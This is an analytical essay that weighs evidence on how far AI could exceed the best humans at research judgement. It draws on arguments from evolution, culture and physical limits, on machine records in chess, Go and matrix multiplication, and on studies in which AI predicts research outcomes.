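Natural selection favours traits that leave more surviving descendants, whether or not they help people make scientific discoveries. Suppose a mutation makes the brain 10 per cent bigger and its owner brilliant at geometry. If the extra tissue uses energy at the usual rate, the owner needs about 2 per cent more calories at rest. In a hungry year, that need could lead to the deaths of more children than geometry saves, and the mutation would die out. The owner alone needs the extra food, while the whole band shares the benefit of any better fish trap the owner invents. Selection can therefore stop well before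 extra brainpower stops improving thought. Organised science is also only about 400 years old, or some 16 generations, far too short for selection to have made people good at choosing experiments.

Evolution also has to work in small steps, each of them useful. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. He notes that no animal has steel bones or wheels for limbs, although engineers find both useful.

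Yudkowsky thinks the history of the human brain suggests that humans are not near the practical limits of general intelligence. Our ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years despite the disadvantages of larger brains, so he infers that extra brain tissue was becoming more valuable, perhaps because the brain was getting better at using it. This is evidence against diminishing returns during that period, but weaker evidence about brains larger than ours, because returns could have started falling at about the size where growth stopped.

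### Universal explainers

David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, makes a more philosophical argument in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch* (2022). He says the brain is Turing-complete, meaning that with enough time and memory it could run any program that any other computer could. He also thinks people can understand any explanation that any other being can. In his view, minds therefore differ in speed and memory, but not in which ideas they can understand.

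The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that aliens might understand things we never could, just as we understand quantum mechanics and apes don't. Deutsch replies that any special hardware in an alien's brain would be a kind of computer, so people could build a device that did the same computation and connect it to their own brains.

Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults are in the lowest band of a literacy survey, where people struggle to total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have come up with the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, provided they had no serious brain damage, because what they lack is knowledge and the desire to acquire it. Patel then pointed out that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQs. Deutsch suggested that parents might be responding to some trait the twins share, but couldn't say which.

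Even if Deutsch is right about all this, humans may not be near the practical limit. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a blog post, compares the situation to that of computers, which can all be Turing-complete and still differ enormously in what they get done.

The travelling salesman problem, which Deutsch mentions, shows how large the difference can be. The task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 30 cities, a computer that checked every route, at a billion routes a second, would need about 10,000 times the age of the universe. A method that builds up from the best partial routes needs about a trillion steps, or roughly 16 minutes at a billion steps a second. Any Turing-complete computer with enough memory can run both programs.

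Research judgement is mostly the ability to find good answers using few resources. A researcher who would find the right experiment only after trying a million wrong ones can reach the answer in Deutsch's sense, but has terrible judgement. Deutsch's idea of adding hardware to the brain doesn't show that the best human performance is a ceiling either, because if the best researchers would need such hardware to keep up with an AI system, the system is already above that level.

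### Brains and the culture around them

François Chollet, an AI researcher known for the programming tool Keras, thinks intelligence depends more on a person's surroundings, and less on the brain, than people assume. In a 2017 essay, he argued that a clever person raised in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape", and that someone born 10,000 years ago with a first-rate brain would never have learned to read. In his view, most human intelligence is in books, tools and institutions, so an AI system with a superhuman brain would achieve little more than a smart person in the same position.

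As evidence, Chollet says that people with exceptionally high IQs don't solve proportionally bigger problems. The website Mind Matters (2018) quotes him as saying that many important scientists had IQs in the 120s or 130s, and that about 50,000 people alive today have IQs of 170 or more. In the interview *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days* (AI Podcast Clips), he describes Einstein as a genius who met a big problem at the right time.

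The IQ figures are weaker evidence than they look, because far more people have moderately high IQs than extremely high ones. If the world's scores followed a bell curve with an average of 100, about 700 million people would score between 120 and 140. That is 14,000 times as many as the 50,000 with scores of 170 or more. Even if each person in the top group were 1,000 times as likely to make a great discovery, the larger group would still make 14 times as many.

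Like Kokotajlo and Lifland, Yudkowsky thinks human minds are a tiny fraction of possible minds, so even Einstein is a poor guide to what other minds could do. MIRI's reply also challenges Chollet's argument by applying it to chimpanzees. They too depend on their surroundings, yet humans went to the Moon even though the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket.

The importance of culture could even be a reason to expect more room for improvement. People today understand far more than people did 10,000 years ago, though their brains are much the same. The computer scientist Bryson (2026) writes in *AI will not "launch" again* that one could say superintelligence has been under way for as long as people have had writing. If so, the best performance in any period depends partly on the tools and knowledge available then, and there's no reason to think today's best is the limit.

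Culture also limits one isolated mind more than it limits a large population of AI systems. Such systems start with much of what humans have written down, and thousands of them can divide up a problem and criticise each other's work. Yudkowsky thinks human brains combine inefficiently. He cites the chess champion Garry Kasparov's win against thousands of people who discussed their moves online, though that was only one game.

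A stronger form of Chollet's argument is that culture supplies information no mind could work out alone. *Limits to Learning*, an online essay, extends this to AI, claiming that data limits any intelligence, whatever it is made of. The sociologist of science Harry Collins makes a related claim about discovery in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (2026). He accepts that computers working with clean data or fixed rules can find things people never could. But somebody first has to decide what counts as data and what is noise, and he thinks this takes membership of a community of scientists who invent new language for unforeseen problems.

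If Collins is right, AI systems will be worst at interpreting messy results, which is a large part of research judgement. This is a more serious worry for laboratory biology than for AI research, where a system can run its own experiments and inspect all the recorded data. But Collins's argument is about access to the scientific community, so it doesn't imply a limit for a system that works alongside scientists every day.

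### How round is the ball?

Chollet has since argued more directly that humans are close to a limit. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and experience. ARC Prize, which bases its tests on this idea, defines artificial general intelligence as a system that learns as efficiently as humans do. *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, by the programmer Alex Towell, quotes a later post in which Chollet compares increasing intelligence to "making the ball rounder". He argues that further improvements hardly matter once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere.

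A simple prediction rule shows what he means. Someone tosses a coin that may be biased, and after each toss we estimate the chance of heads on the next one. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula from probability theory, gives this estimate after *M* heads and *N* tails:

chance of heads = (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives the chance of heads on the next toss as 151/227, or about two thirds. If a coin really lands heads 73 per cent of the time, the rule's estimate will be somewhere near three quarters after a dozen tosses and close to 73 per cent after a couple of hundred. From then on, even someone who knew the true figure would predict barely any better, so the rule has almost no room to improve on this problem.

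Now suppose the tosses alternate perfectly, starting with heads. After eight heads and eight tails, Laplace's rule still gives a 50 per cent chance of heads on the next toss, while a person would be almost sure of heads. The rule is close to the best possible for one kind of problem and useless for another. Human minds may likewise be very good at detecting the patterns our ancestors met but unable to detect others, possibly including some in the results of AI experiments.

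Towell suggests one such blind spot. People can consider only about seven things at once, so they struggle with problems in which hundreds of things affect each other. 500 variables form 124,750 pairs, and someone looking at seven variables at a time sees 21 pairs at each look. They would need at least 5,940 looks to see every pair, and more than 590,000 to see every group of three. Towell's example is protein folding, in which a protein's shape depends on thousands of interactions. People worked on it for decades before AlphaFold, an AI system, learned to predict the shapes.

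Chollet answers that people can make up for most of the machines' advantages in speed and memory with tools such as notebooks and databases. This works for the pairs, since an ordinary statistics program can check them all in a moment, but it works less well when nobody knows what to tell the program to look for. If we count AlphaFold as just another tool, his claim becomes almost impossible to disprove, because anything an AI system did could then count as a human achievement.

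Chollet's best evidence is how little experience people need to learn. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that babies still learn language much faster and more efficiently than AI models do. This shows that AI models have a lot of room to improve, but it doesn't show that babies are near the limit. To know how close people are to the limit, we would have to compare them with an ideal learner. The usual candidate is Solomonoff induction, which considers every pattern a computer program could produce and gives more weight to the simpler ones. No real computer could carry it out, and nobody has measured how far people fall short of it on realistic problems.

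### From mouse to Einstein

Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom picture intelligence as a long line with a mouse near one end, then a chimpanzee, then a "village idiot" and Einstein almost side by side. The gap between the last two looks enormous to us only because we spend our lives comparing people. If the line continues far past Einstein, an AI system that reached the human range might soon surpass it.

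In *The range of human intelligence*, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, disputes the claim that the range of human ability is small. On many tasks, human performance runs from no ability to the best in the world. In one year of the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for students, a third of entrants scored 0 and one scored 100. AI Impacts also notes that machines took decades to go from beginner to champion level at several board games, which would be odd if the human range were small.

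Yudkowsky and AI Impacts are partly measuring different things. Einstein's brain had almost the same design as anyone else's, so he and the village idiot are close together on a scale of brain design, but they are far apart on a scale of achievement in physics, where the village idiot and the mouse both score 0.

AI Impacts also explains how similar brains can perform so differently. Each generation has new harmful mutations, and natural selection takes time to remove them. If some of them impair thinking, people will differ in intelligence even if nobody has a better basic design. Breaking a random part of a machine can make it worse, but doesn't show you how to make it better. The best researchers may just have unusually few harmful mutations. AI Impacts concludes that the range of human intelligence is little guide to how hard it would be to build something smarter, and it doesn't try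 to estimate how far intelligence could exceed ours.

The comparison with chimpanzees is more informative. Humans share about 95 per cent of their genetic material with chimpanzees, according to Yudkowsky, and have brains roughly three times as large. If such a modest change produced science, another change of the same size might produce something equally far beyond it. Deutsch would reply that the step from ape to human was special because it gave us the ability to create explanations, which can be gained only once. We know of only one such step, so we can't tell from it which of them is right. But even if Deutsch is right, minds above ours could still find explanations faster and with fewer resources than we do.

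Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that intelligence falls on a single line. They expect AI to be superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, even within one field. An AI system might remember every experiment its laboratory had run and still misread a result that any graduate student would understand. Its research judgement would depend on which of its weaknesses mattered most, and no single number could describe how far it was from the best human.

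### How far physics allows

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from a research group, tries to put numbers on the space above us. Forethought estimates that better software alone could increase effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, or a trillion times. (An order of magnitude is a factor of 10.)

Forethought estimates that a human brain does 10²⁴ arithmetic operations while learning over a lifetime, compared with 10²⁹ to train a hypothetical GPT-6. If an operation is equally useful in both, the brain learns 100,000 times (5 orders of magnitude) more efficiently. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for possible improvements on the brain, because people spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they learn from is poor material, and evolution found the brain's learning methods by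 blind search. This puts the total room for improvement over GPT-6's training efficiency at 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

The 5 orders of magnitude between the AI model and the brain are room for AI to catch up with humans. Only the second part of the estimate measures the room above humans. It puts the limit at between 10,000 and 10 billion times the efficiency of human learning, or about 10 million times at the geometric midpoint. This is much less than a trillion, but still a great deal of room. It is also the least certain part of the estimate, since nobody has built a learner anywhere near that efficient.

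Chollet could accept these figures and still think people are close to a limit, because Forethought counts how much computation learning takes, while he is interested in how much experience it takes. A mind might need 10 million times less computation than a person and still have to see almost as many examples. The number of examples matters a lot for research judgement if each one is an expensive experiment.

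Physical limits on energy use also leave room for thinking machines more efficient than the brain. Landauer's limit sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. From it, Forethought calculates that conventional computing could reach about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, against about 10¹³ for current chips. If a lifetime's learning takes 10²⁴ operations over 30 years, the brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 15 watts, that is about 7 × 10¹³ operations per joule, seven times as many as a chip but more than 400,000 times below the limit. So even if Laughlin is right that axons are about as thin as they can be, that limit applies to axons and not to thinking machines in general. These figures depend on treating what neurons do as arithmetic, which is a crude approximation.

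On the same figures, a chip needs about 100 watts to match the brain's rate of computation, which is as much power as a whole person uses. A 100-megawatt data centre could therefore do as much raw computing as a million brains. These figures don't show how much better it would be at choosing experiments, because the rate at which extra computing power improves judgement is unknown. Forethought warns that progress could slow long before it reaches the physical limits.

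### What thinking can't replace

Some problems take a long time to solve however good the thinker is. A clever method for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, handles 30 cities in minutes, but each extra city slightly more than doubles the work. A computer a million times faster could manage fewer than 20 more cities in the same time. No known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst cases, though nobody has proved that none exists. This matters less in practice, because programs can very quickly find routes that are nearly the shortest, and a researcher rarely needs the best of all possible experiments.

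Missing information is a harder limit. Mukunda (2026) writes in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, "Intelligence needs input." New cancer treatments need tests on living bodies, which take years to respond. A brilliant scientist can choose better treatments to test but can't make the patients respond sooner. Mukunda also cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said that particle physicists have plenty of theories but not enough accelerator data to choose between them, and who wasn't sure that superintelligence would change this. If two theories predict the same result for every experiment so far, even a perfect mind can't tell from those results which is right.

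One reason Mukunda expects the power of intelligence to stop climbing is that people use it first where feedback is fast and clear, so the remaining problems are those where it helps least. In the semiconductor industry, for example, doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But this only compares human researchers with each other, so it shows that the problems have become harder without showing that a better mind would struggle with them as much as we do.

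Even when only experiments can answer a question, judgement affects how many are needed. Suppose a result has 1,000 equally likely explanations, and each experiment gives a yes or a no. At best, any researcher can rule out half the explanations each time, which takes about 10 experiments. Someone who tests the explanations one by one needs about 500 on average, so perfect judgement would be 50 times faster. But an expert who rules out a tenth of the remaining explanations each time needs only about 66, so perfect judgement would be less than 7 times faster. To need fewer than 10, a researcher would have to invent experiments that give more information. If each experiment had ten equally likely outcomes instead of two, three could be enough.

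How long a series of experiments takes depends on the field. Ten experiments that each need a year of patient data take ten years if each depends on the one before, but ten small AI training runs might take a week. Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times faster might make progress about 50 times faster, because they would still have to wait for their computers. He assumed they had access to computers but not to new physics or biology experiments.

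## How far past the best people have machines gone in other skills?

Machines have overtaken the best people at several skills, and how far they went afterwards gives some indication of whether the best human performance tends to be near a ceiling. Chess, Go and a few technical tasks have good enough data to check how far machines went.

### Chess

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, in which only the gap between two players matters. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as half, is:

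expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A gap of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a gap of 400 gives 0.91.

Magnus Carlsen set the human record for a chess rating, 2,882, in 2014. In 2025 the free program Stockfish was rated about 3,650 on the CCRL list, which volunteers compile from games between programs. With a gap of 768 points, Carlsen at his peak could expect to score about 1.2 points in 100 games against Stockfish, or two or three draws and no wins. A player rated 2,500, the level needed for the grandmaster title, could expect about 10 points in 100 games against Carlsen. In rating points, Stockfish is about twice as far above Carlsen as Carlsen was above that grandmaster.

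Chess programs rarely play serious games against people, so their ratings may not be exactly comparable with human ratings. Even if Stockfish's rating is 200 points too high relative to Carlsen's, he could expect to score fewer than 4 points in 100 games against it.

Chess programs also kept improving after they passed the best human players. AI Impacts reports that they took roughly forty years to climb from 1,300, a modest club player's rating, to the world champion's 2,800, or about 38 points a year. Between 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov, and 2025, the best programs gained roughly another 850 points, or 30 a year.

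Nobody knows how far Stockfish is from perfect play. Most experts think a perfect game ends in a draw, and the top programs now draw so often from the normal starting position that tournament organisers make them start from positions that favour one side. The frequent draws could mean that the programs are nearly perfect, or that they share weaknesses none of them can exploit. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan extrapolated from how players' mistakes shrink as their ratings rise, and estimated that perfect play would have a rating of around 3,600, which Stockfish's rating already exceeds.

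Ratings can also understate how much room for improvement remains. If Stockfish drew nine games in ten against a perfect player and lost the other, it would score 0.45, and the perfect player's rating would be only 35 points higher. Once a player rarely loses, playing better hardly improves its results, so chess has a ceiling on the results that skill can produce as well as on skill itself.

### Go and draughts

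Go programs went further past people than chess programs did. According to AI Impacts, they took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. The following year, in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind rated that version at 3,739 and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, at 5,185. At that gap, the older version would be expected to win about one game in 4,000. AlphaGo Zero won their match 100–0. KataGo, a leading free program today, is probably stronger than AlphaGo Zero, but its ratings are on a separate scale that doesn't include people.

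Handicaps in Go, where a weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, give another measure. Professionals used to guess that a perfect player could give them three or four stones. In 2018 the program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, one of the best players in the world, and won. If the old guess is right, programs had by then covered at least half the distance from the best humans to perfect play.

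Machines that outplay every human still have surprising weaknesses. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find flaws in the Go program KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of its games against a version stronger than any human. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur, learned its method and won 14 games out of 15. An AI system could similarly choose experiments better than any researcher on average but still make the same bad choice whenever a certain kind of problem came up.

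In draughts (checkers), the best human was already close to the ceiling. According to AI Impacts, a program could first challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, and the program Chinook beat the second-highest-rated player in history in 1994. In 2007 Chinook's developers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Marion Tinsley, the greatest human player, had lost fewer than ten games in about forty years, so no program could have improved much on his results.

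### Judging a position and looking ahead

A Go program can find a good move by judging a position at a glance or by playing out possible moves and replies. Judging at a glance is more like research judgement, because a researcher must choose an experiment without knowing how it will turn out.

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero without its ability to look ahead, and its rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055. That rating implies it would win only about one game in 50 against the version that beat Lee Sedol. Most of AlphaGo Zero's lead over people therefore came from looking ahead. A program can do this with little computation because the rules of Go determine exactly what the board will look like after any move. Researchers have no such rules for predicting an experiment's result, so looking ahead often means using chip time to run the experiment.

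Chess lets us measure something closer to a taste multiplier, because we can count how many positions a program has to examine to play at a given level. In 1997, Deep Blue examined about 200 million a second. In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament with a performance rating of about 2,900 while examining fewer than 20,000 a second. In 12 years, programmers had cut the number of positions needed for roughly champion-level play by a factor of about 10,000.

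This makes a thousandfold gain in experiment selection seem less far-fetched, but the comparison here is with an earlier machine rather than with people. Kasparov could have examined only a few positions a second, so by this measure people were still far ahead of both programs. Machines have since closed much of that gap. In 2024 DeepMind researchers reported that a network choosing its moves without lookahead had reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people.

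### A limit with a proof

Matrix multiplication is a rare case in which the human record can be compared with a proven limit. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the standard way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* grids takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about *n*^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of *n* that methods can get arbitrarily close to as the grids grow.

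*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how decades of human work lowered the best known exponent to about 2.371 by 2024. Many researchers expected the true exponent to be 2, which is the lowest conceivable value because any method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices has to produce *n*² numbers.

On 2 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable for matrix multiplication. Several mathematicians then proved the result in other ways or extended it, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) sets out a concrete method. On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better. It shows that a better method could compress certain networks repeatedly until they were smaller than a separate proof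 allows. OpenAI says it has also formalised the exponent in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

The table shows what the exponents mean for two matrices with a million rows and columns each.

| Method | Exponent | Operations, ignoring constant factors | Multiple of the true limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 | 10¹⁸ | 32,000 |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 2,300 |
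| Human record, 2024 | 2.371 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 5.3 |
| True limit | 2.25 | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 1 |

People had removed a factor of about 6,000 and left a factor of 5.3. Researchers who expected an exponent of 2 would have greatly overestimated the remaining factor, putting it at about 170.

But there was more room for improvement than recent progress suggested. The record was about 2.376 in 1990, and the next 34 years of human work lowered the exponent by only about 0.005. The AI-generated proof lowered it by another 0.12.

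These exponents ignore constant factors, which can be enormous. If a method with an exponent of 2.25 needed 1,000 times as many operations as its formula gives, and the 2024 method needed only as many as its own formula gives, the method with the exponent of 2.25 would be faster only for matrices with more than about 6 × 10²⁴ rows. Maier says the result won't change practical computing. Although the human record was close to the limit on this measure, the programs people actually use may still be far from the fastest possible.

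### Making training code faster

Anthropic has a test much closer to everyday AI research. It gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

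If the original code took an hour, the human's version would take 15 minutes and Mythos Preview's about 70 seconds. Anthropic warns against reading much into the 52-fold speedup, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code was. The human figure comes from at most a day's work, and someone with a month might do much better. Still, in under a year the models went from doing slightly worse than a skilled person does in a working day to doing far better.

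METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a smaller effect on a similar job. METR gave people eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further) and randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times faster.

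METR's figure measures the hours people save, while Anthropic's measures how fast the finished code runs. A taste multiplier also measures time saved, so a 52-fold increase in code speed shouldn't be read as a 52-fold taste multiplier.

METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also found, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview could succeed about half the time on tasks that take people at least 16 hours, and that the length of task models can manage has been doubling roughly every four months.

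A task that takes people 16 hours isn't necessarily hard for the best of them. Human times for long tasks can also be uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Unlike chess ratings, these results therefore can't show how far machines have passed the human record.

### Why research judgement may be different

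In all these skills, feedback is fast, clear and easy to get. AlphaGo Zero played about 29 million games against itself in 40 days, and every game ended in a win or a loss. A researcher who ran one experiment every working day would need more than 100,000 years to run as many experiments. Programmers can time code to see whether it has become faster, and proof-checking software can verify a mathematical argument once someone has written it in the right form.

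Research results are usually noisier. Suppose one kind of experiment is better than another, but the difference is half the size of the typical chance variation in results. A researcher would need about 32 experiments of each kind to see the difference clearly. A laboratory that runs ten a week would need more than six weeks to run all 64, whereas a program can play 64 quick games almost at once.

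Luck also limits how much even excellent judgement shows in results, as in poker. In 2019 the poker program Pluribus beat leading professionals by about 5 big blinds (the standard forced bet) per 100 hands, a large margin at that level. But luck commonly moves a player's result by around 100 big blinds over 100 hands, so a player as good as Pluribus would still lose money in about 48 per cent of 100-hand sessions. In forecasting, where chance matters too, AI has so far only roughly matched the best people.

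Newer tests suggest that AI is much weaker where feedback is poor. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article attributes much of AI's progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The method is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as it does in choosing a new research direction.

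Epoch AI likewise found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and may not extend to work that is harder to check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's benchmark with data on real work inside AI companies. The estimated length of tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time was 33 times longer than OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times longer than Google found in its own.

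These weaknesses of current systems may not last, though. METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Chess programs were worse than the best humans for decades before overtaking them, so we can't infer much about where the ceiling is from the fact that current systems are behind.

The comparison applies best to tactical judgement in AI research, where a team can often test a choice on a small model within hours. Anthropic's code task already requires some of this judgement, because the model has to think of a change, time it and decide what to try next. It would be surprising if the best people were at the ceiling in this kind of work. The comparison is much weaker for choosing problems, because an AI system can't carry out millions of research programmes to learn which ones succeed.

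Even for tactical judgement, we can't infer from these examples how much room there is above the best human performance. The best human was almost at the limit in draughts, short of it by a factor of about 5 in the matrix example, and hundreds of rating points below the best programs in chess. Nobody knows how to convert a rating gap into experiments saved.

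## Can AI predict which research will succeed better than experts can?

Some research teams test research judgement by hiding the results of finished studies and asking AI systems and experts to predict them, which avoids a long wait for new results. AI systems have beaten the experts on several of these tests. Whether they have passed the best human judges depends on which experts took part and on what counted as success.

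### Choosing between two AI research ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a judge could tell which of two research ideas would work better, such as two ways of "jailbreaking" a language model (tricking it into answering requests it should refuse). The judge reads a description of each idea and predicts which will do better on more of a given set of benchmarks (standard tests). Wen and colleagues took the ideas and results from conference papers, pairing only ideas compared in the same paper. They used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing.

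Their system searches for related papers, summarises them, and passes the summaries to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that they fine-tuned on the 6,000 known winners. Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from about 52 to 77 per cent. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5's accuracy only from 45 to 54 per cent, so the stronger model apparently learned much more from it. Teaching GPT-4.1 to write out its reasons before answering didn't help.

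A model can seem to predict a result that was in its training data or that its search tool found. Wen and colleagues therefore used only test pairs in which at least one idea had appeared after 1 June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended. They limited the search tool to papers from before that date, removed results from the descriptions, and had students check the test pairs against the original papers.

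They also checked whether the system relied on shortcuts. It did about as well when the older idea was the winner, and adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea didn't mislead it. An AI model suggested 289 more possible shortcuts, such as preferring the more mathematical idea. Accuracy averaged 81 per cent on pairs where a shortcut favoured the winner and 68.5 per cent on the rest, so the system may use some of these shortcuts but doesn't depend on them.

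To compare their AI system with people, Wen and colleagues chose 45 difficult pairs of ideas from five topics in language research. Five researchers judged the pairs in each topic, 25 in all, and spent about nine minutes on each pair. They had published 19 papers each on average, though some had published only two. The researchers' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9 per cent), and the AI system was right on 29 (64.4 per cent). The system also faced stricter marking, because it had to choose the same idea whichever came first.

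The experts did no better than chance, and with only 45 pairs, a lead of seven could be luck. Wen and colleagues also report a human "ceiling" of 60 per cent, based on the best-scoring researcher in each topic, but they picked these researchers by their scores on the same pairs. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs, the average number per topic, the luckiest would typically get about 69 per cent right. The 60 per cent is therefore no evidence that any of the experts could predict these results, and we can learn little from it about how well the best judge in the field would do.

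If the pairs were random and the ideas' values followed a bell curve, 77 per cent accuracy would mean a correlation of about 0.75 between the system's ratings and the true values. On the 45 hard pairs, the correlation would be about 0.44. Perfect judgement could then multiply the gain from choosing from a fixed list of ideas by 1.3 at the first correlation, or 2.3 at the second. These figures are rough because researchers usually compare a new method with established ones rather than choosing comparisons at random.

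The test with the best protection against leakage used 35 unpublished ideas. An AI agent had produced half of them and researchers the other half, and other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours testing each one. Excluding ties, the system correctly predicted whether the new idea would beat the existing method in 21 of 33 cases (63.6 per cent). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, and no experts were tested on the same cases.

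Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got similar accuracy from a far smaller model. They built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score. After training, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), picked the higher-scoring idea in 77.1 per cent of the test pairs. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, without that training, did so in 61.1 per cent.

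This test was easier in some ways. It left out close contests, and its ideas came from the same years as the training examples, so the model didn't have to predict the future. On newer pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, the best trained version got only 49 per cent right, against 46 per cent for GPT-5. Mule and colleagues put chance at 25 per cent, because a model has to pick the same idea whichever order the two appear in. But guessing once per pair and keeping that answer for both orders would score 50 per cent.

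The small model did better on Wen and colleagues' test pairs, reaching 67.5 per cent with no further training. That is well above GPT-4.1's score before fine-tuning but below that of Wen and colleagues' full system. The small model seems to have learned something that carries over to other AI research, though one version's explanations for its choices sometimes called an idea "more recent" when the descriptions contained no dates. Mule and colleagues didn't compare any of their models with people.

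### Predicting results in other sciences

An earlier test, BrainBench, covers neuroscience. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2025) showed language models and 171 neuroscientists two versions of a recent paper's abstract, the original and one with the result changed, for instance from "decreases" to "increases". The models identified the original 81 per cent of the time on average, compared with 63 per cent for the neuroscientists. The human score rose to 66 per cent when only answers from people who rated themselves most expert on the topic were counted.

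Later work suggests that BrainBench requires less scientific judgement than it seems. Wen and colleagues call the task easy, noting that a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, a fairly small model from 2023, scores over 80 per cent. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that versions of GPT-2, a much older and smaller design, matched or beat the experts after training only on neuroscience papers. The GPT-2 models did about as well when trained on text that ran backwards.

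Knowing which findings and phrases tend to go together may therefore be enough. The genuine abstract may also contain clues that someone choosing an experiment would not have, since its authors wrote the introduction after they knew the result.

Even on this test, the models hadn't reached the limit. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* found that combining the models' answers with the neuroscientists', weighted by confidence, gave better results than the models alone. The neuroscientists were clearly worse overall, but they must have known something that the models' answers didn't reflect.

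AI has no clear lead on a harder test covering 33 areas of natural science. In *SciPredict* (2026), leading models correctly predicted 14 to 26 per cent of experimental outcomes, and experts working in their own areas about 20 per cent. But the experts were much better at judging which outcomes could be predicted. They were right on 80 per cent of the questions they considered most predictable and 5 per cent of those they considered impossible to predict. This judgement is valuable in research because someone who knows which results are predictable can skip those experiments and run the others.

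### Learning from what journals accepted

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, measured research judgement against journals' decisions. They turned 120 recent management articles into one-paragraph pitches, leaving out the results and the names of the journal and authors. Judges had to say which of four tiers of journal had published each article. The human judges were 48 editors and editorial board members, and 174 junior researchers. Gong and colleagues also fine-tuned several models on 4,479 other pitches labelled with the correct tier.

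| Judge | Pitches placed in the right tier |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% |
| 11 leading AI models, average | 31.1% |
| Junior researchers, individual average | 31.7% |
| Editors, individual average | 36.2% |
| Best of the 11 leading models | 38.8% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Editors, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |

The winning model had 4 billion parameters and took about an hour to train on one chip. It beat a fairly weak panel, since only about three editors rated each pitch. The majority figure also leaves out 31 pitches on which the vote was tied.

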